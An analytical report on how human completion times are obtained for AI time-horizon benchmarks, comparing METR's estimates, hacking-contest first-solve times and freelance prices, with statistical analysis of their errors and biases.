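METR estimates the length of many tasks in its suite because it has no usable human times for them. The 2025 time-horizon paper used estimates for 21 of its 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026, uses them for 29% of its 228 tasks, or about 66, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR timed its own staff on the very short SWAA tasks, so all the estimates are for longer tasks. About 40% of these longer tasks now have an estimated length, up from about 20% in 2025.

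Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR, where she works, has "guesstimated" times for long tasks more often than it has measured them. METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task, so a length of 16 or 30 hours can hardly be an average of ordinary baseline times. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

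When Cotra wrote in March 2026, the leading model's horizon was about 12 hours, longer than METR had paid anyone to work on a task. The 95% interval for that horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval doesn't account for errors in the task lengths because, as ErnestScribbler points out, METR's analysis treats each length as exact.

### Why timed attempts are missing

A task in METR's suite lacks a measured human time because no baseliner attempted it or none succeeded. Long tasks are expensive to baseline. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, four people who all completed a 30-hour task would earn between $10,500 and $21,000, including bonuses. Paying four people for a 400-hour task would cost $160,000 at the higher rate before any bonus, about as much as METR had spent on all its baselines by 2025. It would also take each person ten working weeks, and few specialists can leave their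 jobs for that long to take a test.

Many engineers also refuse to do long tasks without AI. According to *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an essay on forecasting AI capabilities, baselines could not be obtained for MirrorCode, a benchmark of 24 long software tasks. The essay proposes letting people use agents as they normally would and recording the combined cost of their labour and the AI's. This would make recruitment easier, but it would measure cost instead of task length.

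### Forecasts by researchers and task authors

If METR has no successful baseline for a task, one of its researchers estimates how long it would take, sometimes after consulting an expert. An estimate takes little effort and works for tasks of any length. But the researcher has to imagine how someone else would work, including the mistakes they would make and what they would have to look up.

The SWE-bench Verified annotators greatly underestimated how long easy tasks would take, probably in part because they imagined an engineer who already knew the code, while the APEX-Agents experts overestimated how long their tasks would take. A forecast is useful only if the forecaster and the reader imagine the same kind of person doing the task.

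For very long tasks, the person who wrote the task often estimates how long it would take. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 software projects, such as porting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, from one programming language to another. Eleven contributors wrote the tasks, and each supplied instructions, tests, a reference solution and time estimates. The estimates for human experts range from 40 to 400 hours.

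The people who wrote these tasks know the software well, and each task has a human-written solution, so they have a better basis for estimating its duration than someone who has only read the instructions. But their familiarity could lead them to underestimate how long a newcomer would need. They also had a reason to estimate high, because Desai and colleagues selected tasks partly for long-horizon difficulty. These biases would shift the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger without timing people.

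Before accepting a task, reviewers usually ran a frontier agent on it three times, because they found the difficulty of such long tasks hard to judge from the specification alone. These trials can expose a broken test or an easy shortcut, but they help little in estimating whether a person would need 100 hours or 300. The agents' time limits were only two to ten hours.

### Times from quality checks

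METR also uses times from quality-check runs, in which someone attempts a task to find out whether it works. These times include steps that a forecaster might have overlooked, because someone carried them out.

A tester's job is different from a baseliner's. Testers may stop to record faults, restart after the environment breaks, or try an alternative solution to see whether the scorer accepts it. This lengthens the recorded time unless the tester subtracts it. But a METR staff member who has tested many similar tasks may be faster than an outside professional. Each task usually has only one such time, so chance also has a large effect.

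Paying testers more for reporting more hours, as happened with the HCAST contributor's tester, can distort the figure further. An evaluator could avoid this by paying a fixed fee and taking the time from a screen recording.

### Adding up the steps

Another way to estimate the duration of a long task is to divide it into steps, estimate each step and add the results. People can compare a one-hour step with work they have done before, which they can't easily do for a 200-hour project. If the errors in the step estimates are independent, they also partly cancel.

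Adding up the estimates for each step tends to give too low a total, even when every estimate is right. If ten steps each typically take an hour, and their times vary independently by as much as times vary between METR's baseliners, the whole task typically takes about 13 hours, not ten. This is because a step that goes badly can add several hours, but a step that goes well can't save more than one.

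People can also leave steps out. Desai and colleagues note that effort grows non-linearly with the size of software, partly because changing one component can affect others. Someone who estimates each component separately may forget the work of making them fit together. The method is weakest for work that METR regards as truly long, such as debugging a complex system, where nobody can list the steps before starting.

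### Asking a language model

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models' estimates of how long people would take, because its author could not afford to pay people to do the tasks. WeirdML is his benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks. In one, the solver has to train a program to recognise which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of 512 points.

He asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 to estimate how long the median AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each task. The prompt described the task, the researcher's experience, the equipment and the limit of five submissions. It also included programs that AI models had written for the task and their scores.

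The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author estimated durations for three of the tasks himself before looking at the models' answers. His estimates were about a third of the models' at the lowest score and an eighth at the highest. He thought the models' estimates were too high for the hardest targets, because a researcher with weeks to work could find cleverer approaches, such as labelling the data by hand.

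The author's own estimates are also guesses, since nobody timed a person on these tasks. With the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure, and horizons doubled every 4.8 months. Adjusting the task lengths to match the author's estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter and the doubling time 5.7 months. The horizons are therefore very uncertain, but their growth rate depends much less on which estimates are used.

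The example programs may also have biased the time estimates. They show how well AI models do at each task, and the author included them to help the estimating models judge its difficulty. A model could then give a long human time simply because other models had scored badly. The estimates would not be independent of AI performance, so a good fit between them and agents' success would be weak evidence that they are right.

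### Working backwards from agents' results

*BRIDGE* (2026) infers human times from AI agents' results. It first estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it. On tasks with known human times, this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time, so the method can convert the difficulty of any other task into hours. Horizons calculated this way doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure.

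The method needs no human attempts on the new tasks, but it fails where difficulty and human time are only loosely related. For example, difficulty for AIs hardly changes across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, so an evaluator can't tell from a task's difficulty alone whether it takes a person three minutes or 25.

Similar problems arise with long tasks. If every model fails a task, the results show only that it is too hard for them, and the estimated difficulty depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly linear relationship seen up to 30 hours may not hold for longer tasks. The method is therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones that most need estimates.

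### How accurate the times and estimates are

Barry, a researcher at METR, measured the accuracy of baselines and estimates in March 2026. For the baselines, he used tasks that several people had completed and took the geometric mean of their times as each task's true length. He assumed that each recorded time equals the true length multiplied by a log-normal random error, with the same spread for all tasks. The model fitted reasonably well, and he saw no clear sign that the spread depended on task length.

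For the estimates, he used tasks whose length METR had estimated before people completed them. The people's times served as the true lengths. The table gives the spread of the errors as a standard deviation of natural logarithms:

| Source of the task length | Spread | 80% of values fall within | 95% of values fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | about 3 times the true length | about 5 times |
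| An estimate | 1.05 | about 4 times | about 8 times |

The 80% figures are Barry's, and the 95% figures follow from the same bell curve. "Within 4 times" means between a quarter of the true length and four times it, so a sound estimate for a four-hour task could easily be anywhere from one to 16 hours.

An estimate is somewhat less accurate than a single successful attempt. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so an estimate counts for about 0.55 of a timed success (0.78² / 1.05²). METR ignores its estimate once it has a successful time, although combining the two would be more accurate than using either alone. If one person completes a task in two hours that METR had estimated at six, the best combined figure is about three hours, with the attempt weighted nearly twice as heavily as the estimate.

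The 0.78 spread is probably too low for skilled people as a whole, because it comes only from successful attempts, which leave out many slower people. Some of the 1.05 spread may come from inexact times in the timed attempts. If two people completed each task and Barry didn't correct for this, the estimates' own error would be about 0.9. But he could check estimates only for tasks that people finished. METR relies on estimates for tasks that people didn't finish or never tried, which are likely harder to judge.

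### Why the longest estimates tend to be too long

Barry concludes that most of the longest tasks in METR's suite are probably shorter than their recorded lengths. This can happen even if METR's researchers are equally likely to guess too low or too high, because there are many more medium-length tasks than very long ones. A task with a 16-hour estimate is therefore more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated.

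The size of the effect depends on how the true lengths vary. Let c be the typical true length, s the spread of true lengths and e the spread of the errors, with both spreads on the logarithmic scale. If both follow bell curves on that scale, the most plausible length is

c × (recorded length / c)^k, where k = s² / (s² + e²)

If true lengths centre on one hour with a spread of 1.5, then k for an estimate is 2.25 / (2.25 + 1.10), or 0.67. A task estimated at 16 hours most plausibly takes 16^0.67 hours, or a little over six. The 95% range runs from about one hour to 35, and the task has roughly a one in seven chance of taking 16 hours or more.

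| Recorded length | Most plausible length if estimated | If one person was timed | If four people were timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 13.4 hours |

Timing more people makes the correction smaller because their average contains less error. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the shortest recorded lengths, which tend to be too short.

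The correction also depends on what else the evaluator knows. If METR had deliberately written a set of tasks to take about eight hours, eight hours would be a better centre than one hour, and the most plausible true duration of a task estimated at 16 hours would be 13 hours. SWE-Marathon's projects were written to be long, so using the average for ordinary software tasks would shorten their estimates far too much. But choosing tasks partly for their long estimates would still favour overestimated ones.

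Overestimation is a bigger concern for long tasks that nobody tried than for those that several suitable people failed to finish. For a task that METR estimates at ten hours, the most plausible length with a centre of one hour is 4.7 hours. If two capable people had each worked on it for eight hours without finishing, the most plausible length would rise to about 12.5 hours, which is longer than METR's estimate.

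Barry also tested what would happen if no task in the suite were longer than eight hours, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%. A few extreme overestimates are therefore unlikely to explain the long horizons, but the test doesn't correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task that METR has recorded as six.

### Longer tasks in METR's newer suite

Kinniment and colleagues used both baselining and difficulty estimation for TH2, METR's later suite of harder tasks. They found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. To locate a horizon that long, METR needs tasks that take people more than 27 hours as well as shorter ones. METR could not have measured how long those longer tasks take under the eight-hour limit it used for HCAST.

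If estimates for tasks this long are as accurate as those Barry checked, a task that actually takes 27 hours would have an 80% chance of being estimated at between 7 and 104 hours. Random errors partly cancel across many tasks, but an error shared by the estimators would shift the estimates for all long tasks in the same direction.

METR could check for a shared error by timing people on a sample of the estimated tasks. With one successful attempt on each of ten tasks, the average ratio of measured to estimated length would be accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. With 20 tasks, the factor would be about 1.8. Ten attempts averaging 27 hours would cost $27,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. METR would have to pay people until they finished, because a time limit would again remove the slowest attempts. It would also have to choose the tasks at random, because people picking their own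 would probably avoid the ones hardest to estimate.

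## First-solve times in hacking competitions

For hacking puzzles, evaluators can get human solve times without paying anyone. In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers publish security puzzles that each hide a string of text, called a flag. A team submits the flag to prove it has solved the puzzle, and the contest's website checks it and records the time. Hundreds or thousands of teams may compete over several days. A puzzle's first-solve time is the time from its release to the first correct flag from any team.

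Evaluators like first-solve times because they are free and objective, since a flag is either right or wrong. Competitors also have good reasons to hurry, because organisers often give extra points or prizes for first solves and other players admire the teams that get them. METR's baseliners, in contrast, could earn more by dropping a hard task.

### Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, introduced first-solve time as a scale of difficulty for AI agents. Earlier benchmarks of this kind relied on points that organisers had assigned before anyone attempted the puzzles. Cybench has 40 puzzles from professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024, with first-solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The method of finding these times differed by contest:

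| Contest | Puzzles | Teams | Source of the first-solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every puzzle, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement, minus the puzzle's release time |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement, counted from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Inferred from the organisers' messages |

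Only the SekaiCTF and Glacier figures are true first-solve times. In the Hack The Box contest, a team outside the top eight may have solved a puzzle sooner than the recorded time. For one HKCert puzzle, the organisers announced the first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52 minutes because they assumed, partly from the puzzle's easy rating, that it was released in a second wave four hours in. If it was available from the start, the correct time is 5.6 times as long.

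In 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the puzzles in a single attempt. At least one model solved 73% of the puzzles with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, but none solved a longer one without hints. First-solve times therefore ranked the puzzles well by difficulty for agents. But calculating a time horizon requires times that are accurate in minutes, which a good ranking doesn't guarantee.

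Agents have since overtaken that result. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) cites Anthropic's November 2025 figure that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on its first attempt. Stronger models have come out since, so Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the best ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar change on other contest puzzles. People with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 found the harder puzzles very difficult, but with newer agents even users without security expertise can solve them all.

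### What the clock leaves out

A task length is supposed to be one person's working time, whereas a contest clock measures how long the organisers waited for an answer. The two can differ in either direction:

| Missing from the record | Effect on the apparent length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Too short | Several people can divide one puzzle between them |
| Reused solutions | Too short | Experienced teams may have code from similar puzzles |
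| Late start | Too long | A team may work on other puzzles first |
| Sleep and breaks | Too long | The clock runs through the night |
| Delayed submission | Too long | A team may hold a flag back to hide its lead |

Prizes for first solves discourage teams from holding flags back. Late starts are probably a bigger problem, especially for the 26 Cybench puzzles timed from the start of a contest. If a team opens a puzzle five hours in and solves it in one hour, the recorded time is six hours. A large team can avoid some of this delay by working on many puzzles in parallel, but the record doesn't show how many people worked on each one.

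Agents' contest results have the same gaps. Anthropic reports that its model Claude started a contest 32 minutes late, which lowered its rank because ranking depended partly on speed. Several copies of Claude also worked on different puzzles at the same time.

In newer contests, the first solver may be an AI agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent that solved a puzzle four minutes before the human team M53 in a March 2025 contest. Human solvers may also have AI help. In the 24-hour campus contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), the organisers gave every participant an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same new puzzles. AI can have had little effect on the longer times in Cybench, because its contests are older and the models of 2024 could not solve those puzzles on their own.

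### The fastest of many

Even with a perfect clock, a first-solve time would still belong to the fastest team. The earlier model of programmer speed can show how much this matters. If solvers work independently and their times have a spread of σ, then

first-solve time ≈ median time × e^(−a × σ)

where a is how many standard deviations the fastest of n solvers typically lies below the middle. For 10 solvers a is 1.54, for 100 it is 2.51 and for 1,000 it is 3.24. The table uses σ = 0.78, the spread among METR's successful baseliners, and a puzzle that takes the median solver five hours.

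| Number of solvers | How many times faster the first is than the median | Typical first-solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 3.3 | 90 minutes |
| 100 | 7.1 | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 24 minutes |

The same puzzle therefore tends to have a shorter first-solve time in a larger contest. If every team that entered could solve it, its first-solve time would be about 1.6 times as long among 500 teams at HKCert as among Hack The Box's 4,493 teams. An evaluator who combines puzzles from both contests can't compare their first-solve times directly.

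However, the number of entrants is a poor guide to the number of solvers. In a 2025 contest, only 158 of 403 registered teams solved anything. The spread, σ, is probably higher than 0.78, because METR screened its baseliners, while open contests attract both beginners and professionals. With σ = 1, the first of 100 solvers would be 12 times as fast as the median instead of seven. But people need some minimum time to read a puzzle and submit an answer, so the formula exaggerates the first solver's advantage on very short puzzles.

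The bias can also differ between puzzles in the same contest. Suppose 1,000 teams can solve an easy puzzle and only ten know enough to solve a hard one. The first solve is 12.5 times faster than the median on the easy puzzle but only 3.3 times faster on the hard one. The ratio of the hard puzzle's time to the easy puzzle's time is therefore almost four times as large with first-solve times as with median times. Time horizons based on times stretched in this way would appear to grow too fast. The calculation is rough, because the ten teams are probably better than most of the thousand.

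Different teams set the first-solve times in a contest. One may be fastest on a cryptography puzzle and another on a web puzzle, so an agent that matched every first-solve time would be faster overall than any team that took part.

An evaluator could avoid most of this bias by using the median time of all solvers, which changes little with the size of the contest. Contest websites often record the necessary data, but the sites tend to disappear. Peters tried to collect old submission logs for *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), but most of the sites were missing or inaccessible, and the benchmark makers did not reply to his requests.

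### Two estimates from 2025

Peters used METR's method to calculate time horizons for hacking. He combined Cybench with four other sets of tasks, whose shortest tasks take about a second. Only Cybench had recorded human times, so he used its puzzles as reference points to estimate how long humans would take on puzzles from two student-level contests. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, compared with about an hour for software in METR's work.

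He suggested that first-solve times from elite teams could explain much of this gap. By the formula above, the first of just under 400 solvers is typically ten times as fast as the median, so the bias is large enough to explain all of it. But his tests also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times on the harder puzzles. He also thought hacking might be harder for models than ordinary programming, because a single wrong step can ruin an attempt without any sign of what went wrong.

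Petrov and Volkov (2025) put the horizon at about one hour in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Their organisation, Palisade Research, invited outside developers to enter AI agents in Hack The Box's 2025 contest. The best agent solved 20 of the 62 puzzles and ranked 859th of more than 8,000 teams.

The human times follow Hack The Box's own practice. The clock starts when a participant first downloads a puzzle's files or starts its server, and it stops when they submit the flag. The puzzle's length is the median of these times. This excludes the time before a team opens a puzzle, but sleep and work on other puzzles still count. The median also leaves out participants who never found the flag, as METR's averages do.

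The choice of human times can plausibly explain much of the difference between six minutes and an hour, but the agents also differed. The developers of the best agent had spent about 500 hours on its software, while Peters used a standard scaffold. It is also unclear whose median the one-hour figure represents. In the text, Petrov and Volkov attribute it to the median participant, but they label the graph as showing the top 1% of teams. They report that the horizon stays within the same order of magnitude whichever share of the top teams counts as expert.

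### Times from security professionals

Peters later founded Lyptus Research, which repeated his study in 2026 with the help of ten security professionals. The best models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If the horizon had kept doubling every five months, as Peters found in 2025, it would have grown from six minutes to only about 25 minutes by then.

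New human times are probably a large part of the reason. The table compares the ranges in Peters's first study with those in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study:

| Task set | First study | Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench, short terminal commands | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash, longer terminal commands | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
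| InterCode-CTF, beginners' puzzles | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF, university-level puzzles | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

On the professionals' scale, Cybench's shortest time is almost 19 times its shortest first-solve time, and its longest is about a quarter of its longest first-solve time. The longest time is therefore only ten times the shortest, compared with about 750 times for first-solve times. One would expect this narrower range if many teams raced to solve the easy puzzles, while the clock for the hard ones included sleep and late starts. However, the Lyptus study must have left out many tasks, since it had 291 across seven sets and Peters's original five sets had 552. Some of the most extreme puzzles may have been among those left out, which would also narrow the range.

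Some of the professionals' times are estimates. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter issue that covers the study, describes the data as records of completed tasks and time estimates that the professionals calibrated. Estimates tend to avoid extremes, which would also narrow the range.

Long-run growth was also slower in the Lyptus study, where horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, compared with every five months in the first study. Counting only from 2024, the Lyptus doubling time was 5.7 months. The longer times for short tasks would slow the measured long-run growth, because they raise the horizons of the weakest models most. First-solve times explain at most part of the change, because the terminal commands never came from contests.

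Raising the agents' limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, made nearly as much difference as the new human times. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from two million to ten million tokens. Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, though, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

Timing professionals is affordable for a small study. Peters reports paying the professionals a total of about $10,000 in an update on his Manifund funding page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. An evaluator with less money could time professionals on a sample of puzzles and use the results to convert first-solve times for the rest into estimated professional times.

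### AISI's measurements

The UK's AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its own security suite, and experts estimated how long the others would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives horizons at 80% success and limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which corresponds to roughly an hour at 50% success if β is 1.

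In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for evaluating these two models. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few measured times for them. If its times and estimates are as accurate as METR's, the average length of those six tasks is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

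However, more accurate times would not be enough to measure the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It is now building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

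## Wages and freelance payouts as measures of task size

Evaluators can reuse prices from freelance markets, much as they can reuse records from hacking contests. If nobody has timed a task but a client once paid $500 for it, they can treat the price as a rough sign of how much work it took, although a price depends on much more than the amount of work.

### Three amounts for one bug fix

There are three ways to measure a task in money. Its labour cost is the hours it takes multiplied by a wage. Its price is what the buyer pays for it. Its value to the buyer is what the buyer gains from having it done. In the invented example below, an online shop's payment page rejects some customers' cards, and a developer needs three hours to fix it.

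| Measure | How it comes about | Amount | Hours it suggests at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost | Three hours at a wage of $60 | $180 | 3 |
| Price | The shop offers $250, finds no takers and raises the offer to $1,000 | $1,000 | 17 |
| Value to the buyer | The fault would have cost $500 a day for 60 days | $30,000 | 500 |

Only the labour cost gives the right task length. The three amounts also change for different reasons. A developer who already knew the site might need 20 minutes, which would cut the labour cost to $20 without changing the fix's value to the shop. If the shop had twice as many customers, the fix would be worth twice as much and take no longer.

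### Three benchmarks with money attached

SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses prices to measure task size. Kwa and colleagues describe it as 1,400 freelance programming tasks from the online marketplace Upwork, with real payouts totaling more than $1 million. The tasks come from Expensify, which makes software for expense claims. Payouts ranged from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. Expensify made an offer for each task and could raise it if nobody delivered an acceptable solution.

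In SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, automated tests operate the finished app as a user would, and the model gets credit for the full payout only if its code passes. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. In the management tasks, the model chooses between freelancers' proposals and gets the credit if it picks the one the original manager picked.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, measures task size by labour cost. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on the kind of work they do in 44 occupations. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted as contributors. The professionals reported how long each task takes in real life, and others from the same occupation checked the figures. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the occupation's median US wage, which they think understates the cost of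 such experienced workers.

The average task in GDPval's public set of 220 takes 6.7 hours and is worth $361 by this method. But the paper's summary table lists an average of 9.5 hours for the same set, about 40% more.

Professionals from the relevant occupation grade the results by comparing a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. A comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included the model's name. Two graders agree only about 71% of the time.

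*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of trades, including animation, architecture and music. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them from Upwork freelancers. The freelancers supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work, and reported the hours and the price. Some of these prices are what the freelancer considered a fair fee, not what a client paid. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as being at least as good as the human's.

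| Benchmark | Money measure | Best score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, public coding tasks | Price | About 26% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | About 81% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| GDPval, as good as or better than the human's work | Labour cost | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Price | 2.5% (Manus) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

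The 74% for GDPval was the top score when Brand and Burnham (2026) compared such benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* That score and the SWE-Lancer score predate the strongest current models, which would probably do better. The Remote Labor Index figure comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, which Hinchcliffe (2026) cites in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. In the same comparisons, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

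### Why payouts might not predict success

OpenAI found no correlation between a SWE-Lancer task's payout and a model's success on it, as Kwa notes in his January 2026 comments for METR. If a higher payout meant more work, models should fail more often on the higher-paying tasks. Kwa had expected payouts to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and wrote that he still did not know why payouts don't predict success.

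If Expensify raised an offer until someone accepted, the final payout partly reflects how long the task went unsolved, which should make it a better guide to difficulty. Suppose the company offers $250 each for a two-hour fix and a twelve-hour fix. A freelancer takes the first at once, but nobody takes the second until the offer reaches $1,000. The final prices then reflect the work better than the original offers did. Rising offers could hide the difficulty only if they rose for some other reason, such as few freelancers looking that week, or chores that put people off but aren't hard for a model.

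Payment for coordination is another possible explanation. A freelancer has to propose a solution, wait for approval and respond to reviewers, while the model only has to write code that passes the tests. If coordination adds three hours to every job, a half-hour fix takes 3.5 hours and a four-hour fix takes seven, so an eightfold difference in coding time becomes a twofold difference in paid time. The longer fix still pays more, so a fixed amount of coordination would weaken the correlation without removing it.

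Urgency can raise the price of an easy fix and so adds noise. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how noisy freelance prices are. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between price and hours, both on logarithmic scales. If price is related to success only through hours, then

correlation of price with success = correlation of price with hours × correlation of hours with success

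If the correlation between hours and success were −0.5, the correlation between price and success would still be about −0.39. Urgency would have to make SWE-Lancer's prices far noisier than these to hide the relationship completely.

The weak relationship may instead be between human hours and model success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as human time increases. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The center therefore decided against calculating time horizons from these projects. In GDPval, by contrast, success fell steadily as tasks got longer.

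SWE-Lancer's tasks are all software, where human time usually predicts success. But they come from one company, so the time they take may vary much less than their prices do, and differences in time within a narrow range predict little, as in METR's pull-request experiment. None of these explanations is established. Timing engineers on a few dozen SWE-Lancer tasks would show whether price is a poor measure of hours or whether hours don't predict success on these tasks.

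### Converting prices into hours

Within one market, price can be a fairly good guide to hours. Prices and hours in the Remote Labor Index roughly follow lognormal distributions, and their averages and medians imply spreads of about 1.52 for price and 1.36 for hours, in natural logarithms. Someone who knew only a project's price, and how price and hours are related in this market, could predict its hours with an error of about

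1.36 × √(1 − 0.785²) = 0.84

That is almost as accurate as one timed success in METR's data (0.78) and more accurate than METR's estimates (1.05). But the comparison overstates the accuracy of prices, because the same freelancer reported both the price and the hours. Freelancers who had forgotten their hours may have worked them out from the price and their usual rate.

Dividing every price by the same hourly rate would also exaggerate differences in task length. The same figures imply that a project with ten times the price typically takes only about five times as long, so an evaluator using a fixed rate would record a fivefold increase in length as a tenfold one. In a set of tasks where length does predict success, time horizons would then appear to double about 1.4 times as fast as they actually do.

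Hourly rates also differ between markets:

| Source | Average hours | Average amount | Amount per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's public tasks | 6.7 | $361 | $54 |
| Remote Labor Index projects | 28.9 | $633 | $22 |
| Those freelancers' whole record on Upwork | 2,341 | $23,364 | $10 |

Location probably explains part of the gap. GDPval applies US wages to every task, while Upwork freelancers compete with people in countries where pay is much lower. Fees also depend on bargaining, and a newcomer may accept a low fee to get a first good review. The Remote Labor Index prices are not adjusted for inflation, though most projects with known dates are from the past five years.

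Scarce skills also raise prices. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which takes 29 hours. A ranking by price would therefore put the lawyer's task above the longer project. GDPval uses one wage per occupation, which removes pay differences due to location and bargaining but keeps those between occupations. Its method also adds no information about a task's length, since it only multiplies the reported hours by a wage.

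### Comparing the price with an agent's cost

Money is a more useful measure than hours for deciding whether to use an agent. Evaluators measure the cost of running an agent in dollars, so they need the human cost in dollars to compare the two. Using dollars also lets them add up savings across trades with very different wages.

On GDPval's public tasks, running GPT-5 cost 474 times less than paying a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the cost of having an expert check each result and of redoing the task whenever the model's work was not better than the professional's. Checking took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. GPT-5 won on 39% of tasks, and with these costs included, using it was only 1.18 times cheaper than hiring the professional alone. As with METR's maintainers, checking and redoing used up most of the saving. A model has to win about 24% of the time to save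 any money. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it raised the cost. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic.

The Remote Labor Index measures autoflation, the percentage by which agents lower the total cost of completing all its projects. It uses the cheapest acceptable result for each project, whether from a person or an agent. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, likewise counts a failure as a saving of zero. But a client who can't tell in advance which projects an agent will complete also has to pay for the failed attempts.

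If a client tries an agent on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the agent saves money only if its average cost per attempt is below its success rate times the freelancers' average price. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, so its break-even cost was about $100 per attempt, while the Center for AI Safety allowed it up to $150. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the break-even cost would be $261. Both break-even costs exclude the cost of checking the agent's work and assume that the projects the agent completes are as expensive, on average, as the rest.

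### Why solved tasks are not income

SWE-Lancer's subtitle is about whether AI models can earn $1 million from freelance work, and the Remote Labor Index reports "dollars earned". These sums are the total past prices of the tasks a model solved in a test. They don't show how much an agent could earn by offering its services.

A few expensive projects can dominate a total measured in dollars. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, or 16% of the benchmark's total of $143,991. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six projects worth a combined $1,720. An agent that completed only the most expensive project would have scored 13 times as high by dollar value.

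Mazeika and colleagues call the $143,991 the profit from completing every project, but this is revenue because it doesn't subtract the agent's costs. At $150 per project, those costs would be $36,000.

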